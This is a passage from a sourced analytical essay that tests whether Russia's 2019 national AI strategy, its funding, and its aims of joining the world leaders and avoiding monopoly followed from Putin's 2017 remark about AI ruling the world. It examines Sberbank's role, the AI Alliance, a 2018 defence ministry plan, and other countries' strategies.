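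Russia clearly beat these targets, but they were low. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted about 4,000 papers in 2024 alone. The counts are also uncertain. Russia's national AI portal credits Russian scientists with 451 papers at top conferences from 2021 to 2023, about 150 a year, while the ministry counted 111 in 2024. Output may have fallen, but more likely the portal included more authors or conferences.

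All the planned growth in the training target before 2024 was in further professional training, although Petrella and colleagues label the target as specialists trained in higher education. The passport's drafters took the existing 650 a year and added people with state vouchers for further training. In 2021, for example, they added 1,266 to reach a target of 1,916. They included graduates of new master's programmes only in 2024, when they added 2,000. Further training is quicker to provide than a degree and usually much less thorough.

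Results for the other parts of the project are patchy. The project set up six research centres at universities and scientific institutes, which received 2.4 billion roubles in grants and attracted over 1 billion more, and over eleven months it gave 300 start-ups 1.6 billion roubles, about 5 million each (AK&M's *For 11 months, 300 AI startups received state support*). The project ended in 2024, but the government kept the name for a successor. TASS's *Russia selected 13 research teams as part of federal project* reports that the government had selected 13 teams for it by November 2025.

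### The alliance, the subcommittee and the investment fund

Gref announced an AI Alliance in November 2019. The economy ministry supervised it, and its founding members were Sberbank, Yandex, Mail.ru, Gazprom Neft, the mobile operator MTS and the Russian Direct Investment Fund, according to bne IntelliNews' *Sberbank to create AI alliance, launches supercomputer* (2019). Apart from MTS and the fund, these were the organisations that had worked on the strategy. They could now lobby through the alliance for laws on personal data and driverless vehicles.

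A year later, Petrella and colleagues saw little cooperation between the alliance's members. They named one success, which was lobbying for the law that let companies test technology under relaxed rules. But the alliance lasted, and it later commissioned an introductory AI course from the Higher School of Economics, a Moscow university.

Sberbank drafted the plans and stood to gain from them. Its head, Gref, also helped oversee them as co-chair of the government's subcommittee on AI, alongside the economy minister. Tarasenko's chart lists Maxim Oreshkin as the minister. Maxim Reshetnikov, who succeeded him in 2020, is named as co-chair in CSET's translation of a ministry notice, *Development of Artificial Intelligence*.

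The investment fund reported the largest sum from abroad. In May 2019 it said it had raised $2 billion for Russian AI companies from sovereign funds and corporations in the Middle East and Asia, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Raises $2Bln for Investment in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). This was about 130 billion roubles, over four times the federal money later approved for the AI project. But the fund had only screened 100 projects and begun talks with 20, and it planned five to ten investments a year. The $2 billion was what partners were prepared to invest, and how much reached Russian companies is unconfirmed.

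### Did Sberbank write a plan for itself?

One objection is that Sberbank wrote a national plan that served its own interests. It offered 112 billion roubles in February 2020, but planned to spend almost 55 billion of that on AI for its own business, and this counted towards the national total. Petrella and colleagues think the bank would probably have made these investments anyway. According to an indicative budget in Tarasenko's slides, Sberbank expected to spend 120 to 150 billion roubles on AI by 2024, more than half of it on its own staff, training and the companies in its group.

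The reply is that the 55 billion roubles was the bank's own money, not a subsidy. The remaining 57 billion was for software, research and better data, which others might also use. The approved federal project did not openly favor Sberbank either. Its largest federal allocations were for small companies and open-source developers (7.1 billion roubles), hardware (6.9 billion), research centres (5.7 billion) and pilot projects (5.3 billion).

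The reply addresses the charge that Sberbank took public money, but not the charge that the bank made the national effort look larger than it was. Without the 55 billion roubles for Sberbank's own business, the total falls from 244 billion to 189 billion. The bank also strongly influenced priorities, and the roadmap favoured decision systems, speech and language, which are all useful to a bank. Many other industries need them too, so this is weak evidence of bias.

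Sberbank's AI spending has since far exceeded the state's. In November 2025, Gref said that the bank had invested just over 100 billion roubles in AI in 2024 and 150 billion in 2025, and would invest 350 billion in 2026 (Interfax's *Sberbank to increase investments in AI to 350 bln rubles in 2026* (2025)). The government had planned to allocate 5.2 billion to the AI federal project in 2024, about a twentieth of what Sberbank spent that year. Gref credited AI with 1.4 trillion roubles of income over 2024 and 2025, a figure that depends on how the bank attributes income to AI. He conceded that generative AI, which was receiving nearly all the new money, was not yet paying for itself.

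By March 2026, Sberbank and Yandex had proposed that the government either fund an investment programme at 400 billion roubles a year or pay 450 billion roubles for a data centre that several companies could use, according to www1.ru (2026), which cites RBC. The authorities were not ready to provide the money and discussed tax breaks and ways to stimulate demand instead.

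## Does the strategy follow from the 2017 remark?

Putin approved the strategy 25 months after the 2017 remark, so the first part of the follow-through claim is true. But this timing is weak evidence that the remark led to the strategy, because Putin signed hundreds of other decrees in the same period. Petrella and colleagues, for example, introduce the national goals of May 2018 as coming "almost a year" after the remark. The gap was eight months, and the goals included aims outside AI, such as longer life expectancy and less poverty.

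### The speech of 30 May 2019

The best evidence that the remark led to the strategy is a speech Putin gave while officials were still drafting the text. On 30 May 2019 he held a meeting on AI policy at School 21, a Moscow programming school that the state and Sberbank had set up. He told the meeting that if someone gained a monopoly in AI, the consequences were clear: "they will rule the world". TASS's *Putin notes importance of developing AI technology for quick decisions* (2019) also quotes him demanding technological sovereignty in AI, which he called the most important condition for the health of Russian business, people's quality of life, and the country's security and defence.

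So Putin took the idea behind the remark to the people making the policy four months before he signed the strategy. Other points from the speech appear in the strategy too. Defense One's *Putin Drops Hints about Upcoming National AI Strategy* (2019) reports that he listed Russia's advantages as strong teaching in mathematics and physics and wide access to mobile phones and the internet. Paragraphs 13 and 14 of the strategy list much the same advantages. He also asked for AI methods modelled on the human brain and a flexible legal basis for AI, and the strategy includes a version of each.

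This overlap is weaker evidence because a draft already existed when Putin spoke. Igor Kalyaev (2019), who chaired a state council on digital technology and AI, writes in *Искусственный интеллект: камо грядеши?* ("Artificial intelligence: whither goest thou?") that Putin received a draft from the digital ministry and Sberbank on the day of the speech. Putin's speechwriters had probably seen it, so the list of advantages and the demand for sovereignty could have passed from the draft into the speech. The line about ruling the world is the part most likely to have come from Putin himself, and the final strategy has nothing like it.

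Putin had also changed the condition for ruling the world from leading in AI in 2017 to holding a monopoly in it in 2019. A country that believes the 2017 version has to win, while one that believes the 2019 version only has to prevent a monopoly, which it might manage from far behind if it keeps a working AI industry of its own. This was a shift of emphasis, since the 2017 remark also included an objection to monopoly, but the 2019 version is much closer to the policy Russia adopted.

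A more recent event could explain the demand for sovereignty. Two weeks before the speech, the American government put the Chinese company Huawei on a trade blacklist, which cut it off from many American components. In *The Outsider*, a study for the French research institute Ifri, Nocetti (2020) links Putin's talk of urgency to the Huawei affair, which showed what could happen to a country that relied on foreign chips and sensors.

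### What was already under way

Seventeen months passed between the remark and the first published order for a strategy, in January 2019. Slow drafting cannot explain this gap, as there was no known earlier order to draft one. Once Putin gave the order, the strategy was ready for him to sign in just over eight months. He had also passed up an obvious opportunity in May 2018, when he decreed nine national goals. One was to speed up the adoption of digital technology, but none was specifically about AI. Nocetti writes that the strategy ended "two years of speculation" about why the authorities were so slow to take up the subject.

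The government approved the Digital Economy programme in December 2018, and the order for an AI strategy came about five weeks later. Someone who thinks the strategy followed from the 2017 remark could explain the delay by saying that the strategy needed a programme to fit into. That explanation is reasonable, but it makes the strategy look like the next step in a digital programme that Russia was pursuing anyway.

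Putin publicly called for a national AI programme in a similar setting, his annual address to parliament on 20 February 2019. According to Kremlin.ru's *Presidential Address to Federal Assembly* (2019), he introduced the address as mainly about "domestic social and economic development" and the goals set in May 2018.

Some of the groundwork is older than the remark. Paragraph 2 of the strategy, in CSET's translation, gives its legal basis as the constitution, a 2014 law on strategic planning, and three presidential decrees. One is the decree of May 2018. Putin signed the other two before he spoke in Yaroslavl:

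- Decree No. 642 of 1 December 2016 approved a strategy for science and technology. One of its priorities included systems for "machine learning and artificial intelligence", a phrase that also appears in the full name of Kalyaev's council.
- Decree No. 203 of 9 May 2017 approved a strategy for an "information society" up to 2030. It named AI as one of the main directions for Russian information technology.

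In July 2017, about five weeks before the remark, the government approved an early version of the Digital Economy programme. It listed "neurotechnologies and artificial intelligence" among the technologies it would support, and the 2019 AI roadmap has the same phrase in its title.

Paragraph 2 lists the strategy's legal foundations, where nobody would expect to find a talk to schoolchildren, so the remark's absence means nothing. But the two older decrees show that Putin had already signed policy on AI nine months before the remark.

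The companies that worked on the strategy had their own reasons to care about AI. Sberbank already had its AI venture fund, and in June 2017 Gazprom Neft and Yandex agreed to work together on machine learning for the oil industry. Petrella and colleagues conclude that such projects were driven by demand inside these organisations and were not part of any government effort.

### The wave of national strategies

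Many other governments were writing AI strategies at the same time. In September 2019, a month before Putin signed Russia's, Russia submitted a survey of them to the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. The Russian Federation's *Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) and IMT-2020 (5G) Networking Technologies* (2019) dates the start of the race for AI leadership to 2017 and counts five national strategies from that year and thirty from 2018 and 2019. Its entry for Russia says the country did not yet have a national strategy.

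Canada, Japan and China all published national AI strategies before Putin spoke in Yaroslavl. China's came out six weeks earlier, so the remark may have been a reaction to it.

The survey found that only the United States and China were aiming for first place. Most of the others wanted to be among the leaders or to lead in some part of the field, and Russia soon adopted a similar goal.

| Country | Date | Aim |
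|---|---|---|
| United States | 2016 onwards | Keep its leadership |
| China | 2017 | Lead the world by 2030 |
| Finland | 2017 onwards | Be one of the top countries at applying AI |
| France | 2018 | Be a global leader in research, training and industry |
| United Kingdom | 2018 | Be a global leader in AI |
| Russia | 2019 | Join "the group of world leaders" |

Russian officials often mentioned these other strategies when they explained their own. The economy ministry begins its web page on AI, which CSET also translated, by noting that more than 30 countries had a strategy, including Canada, Kenya and Denmark. Tarasenko, the deputy economy minister, said in 2020 that "we weren't the first" and that this had given Russia a chance to study what worked elsewhere, according to a conference summary on investinregions.ru. Kalyaev wrote more bluntly that every self-respecting state considers it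 a duty to have a national AI programme, and that Russia was trying not to fall behind. Putin reminded the meeting of 30 May that many countries already had strategies.

Russia would almost certainly have had an AI strategy without the remark. About thirty governments adopted one without, as far as is known, any comparable remark from their leaders. Russia also had more to build on than many of them, with two decrees that named AI, a digital programme and a state bank that was already investing.

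The remark could still have raised AI's standing. Nocetti writes that Russian officials habitually take up fashionable technologies to show loyalty to the Kremlin, and at least some of them probably noticed what Putin had told a million schoolchildren. But the effect is hard to find. AI conferences and debates multiplied in Russia from 2018, but they also did in the rest of Europe. By Nocetti's count, Russia was only the 30th country to adopt a strategy, so the remark did not make it quick to adopt one.

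### Leadership or fear of monopoly

The strategy does not aim for first place in AI, so it fits poorly with a literal reading of Putin's 2017 remark, since only one country can rule the world. Its goals are for Russia to join "the group of world leaders" (paragraph 17), gain a significant share of the global market (paragraph 12) and take leading positions in AI (paragraph 23). Its most confident claim is that Russia has considerable potential to become "an international leader" (paragraph 13). Putin expressed a similar level of ambition a month after signing the strategy. TASS reported that he said Russia should become "one of the global leaders" in AI and called this a question of the country's place in the world.

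The two texts match better on monopoly. In the Associated Press translation of his 2017 remarks, Putin called it "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly position. Paragraph 16 of the strategy warns that a few leading participants in the AI market are trying to secure their dominance and putting up barriers against everyone else. Paragraph 17 calls the strategy a necessary condition for Russia's "technological independence". If the danger is that one country will control AI, joining a group of leaders is a sensible response, because no country has a monopoly when several lead.

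But paragraph 16 is about established firms keeping newcomers out of a market, a complaint that any country that started late could make without seeking world domination. Nocetti notes that the strategy says little about international competition, treats the subject in economic more than geopolitical terms, and concentrates on domestic matters. The government also wanted to avoid foreign technology before Putin made the remark. Western sanctions after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 had already led it to promote Russian substitutes for imports in many industries. The shared worry about monopoly is good evidence that Putin and the drafters saw the world in a similar way, but it only weakly supports the claim that the drafters got the idea from his remark.

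Putin raised the issue of monopoly again on 24 November 2023, when he announced the revised strategy. According to TASS's *West’s monopoly on AI 'dangerous'*, he found the "monopolistic dominance of such foreign technology in Russia" unacceptable. GZERO Media's *Putin takes aim at West’s “AI monopoly”* summarises this more broadly, as a warning that the West should not be allowed a monopoly in AI. That summary makes it sound like the 2017 remark, except that it names the West.

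His reasons had changed too. Euronews' *Vladimir Putin plans AI boost in Russia* (2023) quotes him complaining that Western search engines and generative models sometimes "simply ignore and cancel Russian culture". He added that an AI built to Western standards could be "xenophobic", the Associated Press reported. In 2017 he had worried that a monopoly on AI would give its owner power over the world, but in 2023 he worried about what foreign chatbots would tell Russians. He expanded on this worry in November 2025, when he said that AI models can shape people's worldviews and that Russia "cannot allow critical dependence on foreign systems" (TASS's *Russia cannot allow critical dependence on foreign AI technologies*).

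These later speeches suggest that Putin's dislike of monopoly was sincere, and Russia's position gave him reason for it. GZERO Media cites a count of significant machine learning systems that lists 16 for the United States and one for Russia. But Putin gave the speeches four and six years after the strategy, so they cannot explain what its drafters wrote. Even for the revision, he gave a more ordinary reason, the "swift growth in technologies" since 2019, according to Interfax's *Putin to endorse AI development strategy shortly*.

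### The military plan of March 2018

A military plan may have been a more direct response to the remark than the strategy was. On 14 and 15 March 2018, six and a half months after the remark and well before the strategy, the Ministry of Defence held a conference on AI with the science ministry and the Russian Academy of Sciences. The conference produced a ten-point plan, which *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues, 2021), a report by the American research organisation CNA, describes as the government's first proposal on AI. A military plan would also fit Putin's prediction, in the same remark, of wars between drones.

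The plan called for:

- a consortium of organisations working on AI and big data
- a fund to provide expertise on automated systems
- a state system for AI training and education
- an AI laboratory at Era, the ministry's research campus on the Black Sea
- a national AI centre
- monitoring of AI development around the world
- war games about AI
- checks on "AI compliance"
- discussion of AI proposals at military forums
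- an annual AI conference.

Nocetti makes the fullest case that the ministry is central to Russian AI. He argues that the defence sector dominates basic research and practical applications, and that military uses "lurk behind every recommendation" of the strategy, though it never mentions them. He also points to the Foundation for Advanced Research, Russia's counterpart to the American military research agency DARPA, which ran 46 laboratories.

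Like the civilian account, this one has a problem with dates, because the ministry was already interested in AI before Putin's remark. The foundation opened in 2012 and had concentrated on military robots since 2015. Nocetti traces the armed forces' use of the term "artificial intelligence" to a round table at a military forum that ran from 22 to 26 August 2017, about a week before Putin's talk in Yaroslavl.

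The known sums are also small. The foundation's budget was around $60 million a year, about 2 per cent of DARPA's. Petrella and colleagues cite estimates that the ministry spent between $12 million and $36 million a year on AI research, but warn that secrecy makes such figures hard to check. Even after the cuts, the government approved about $100 million a year for the civilian AI project, at 2020 exchange rates. Petrella and colleagues describe state-owned companies, rather than the armed forces, as the centre of Russian AI, and Edmonds and colleagues think that economic modernisation best explains the country's goals.

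The ministry's plan fits the remark better than the strategy does on timing and on drones, but there is no more evidence that the remark caused the plan than that it caused the strategy. The plan does weaken the claim that the strategy followed through on the remark, because if the government's first AI plan after Yaroslavl came from the Ministry of Defence, the strategy was at most a later response. The strategy was not simply a continuation of the plan, because the plan contained nothing about private companies and the civilian documents of 2019 relied heavily on them.

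### The money

Defense One's *Russia's AI Quest is State-Driven* gives the figure that best supports the claim that Russia followed through on Putin's remark. It reports that the government's six-year AI budget rose from $1.3 billion to about $6.1 billion as the strategy came out. Nocetti attributes the same increase to the decree, but the decree contains no amounts. The larger figure is almost certainly the AI roadmap's 392 billion roubles converted into dollars, and only about a seventh of that was to come from the state budget.

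The government eventually approved 29.4 billion roubles of federal money for the AI project over four years, less than a third of what Sberbank had requested. In December 2020, according to Edmonds and colleagues, a deputy prime minister told Putin that the project would cost 86.5 billion roubles, including 55 billion from Sberbank. France, which had similar aims to Russia's, had promised €1.5 billion for AI by the end of President Macron's first term, more than four times the Russian federal allocation at 2020 exchange rates.

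### Verdicts on the four parts

- **Order of events:** true. The strategy came second, under the same president.
- **Cause:** unproven, and probably false if it means that Russia would have had no strategy without the remark. It is more likely that both came from an interest in AI and a fear of dependence that Putin already had. The speech of May 2019 leaves room for a smaller influence on how he presented the policy.
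- **Content:** partly true. The strategy fits Putin's objection to monopoly quite well but is not a plan to rule the world or even to come first.
- **Resources:** false. The state allocated too little for world leadership, and less than its own planners had requested for a more modest goal.
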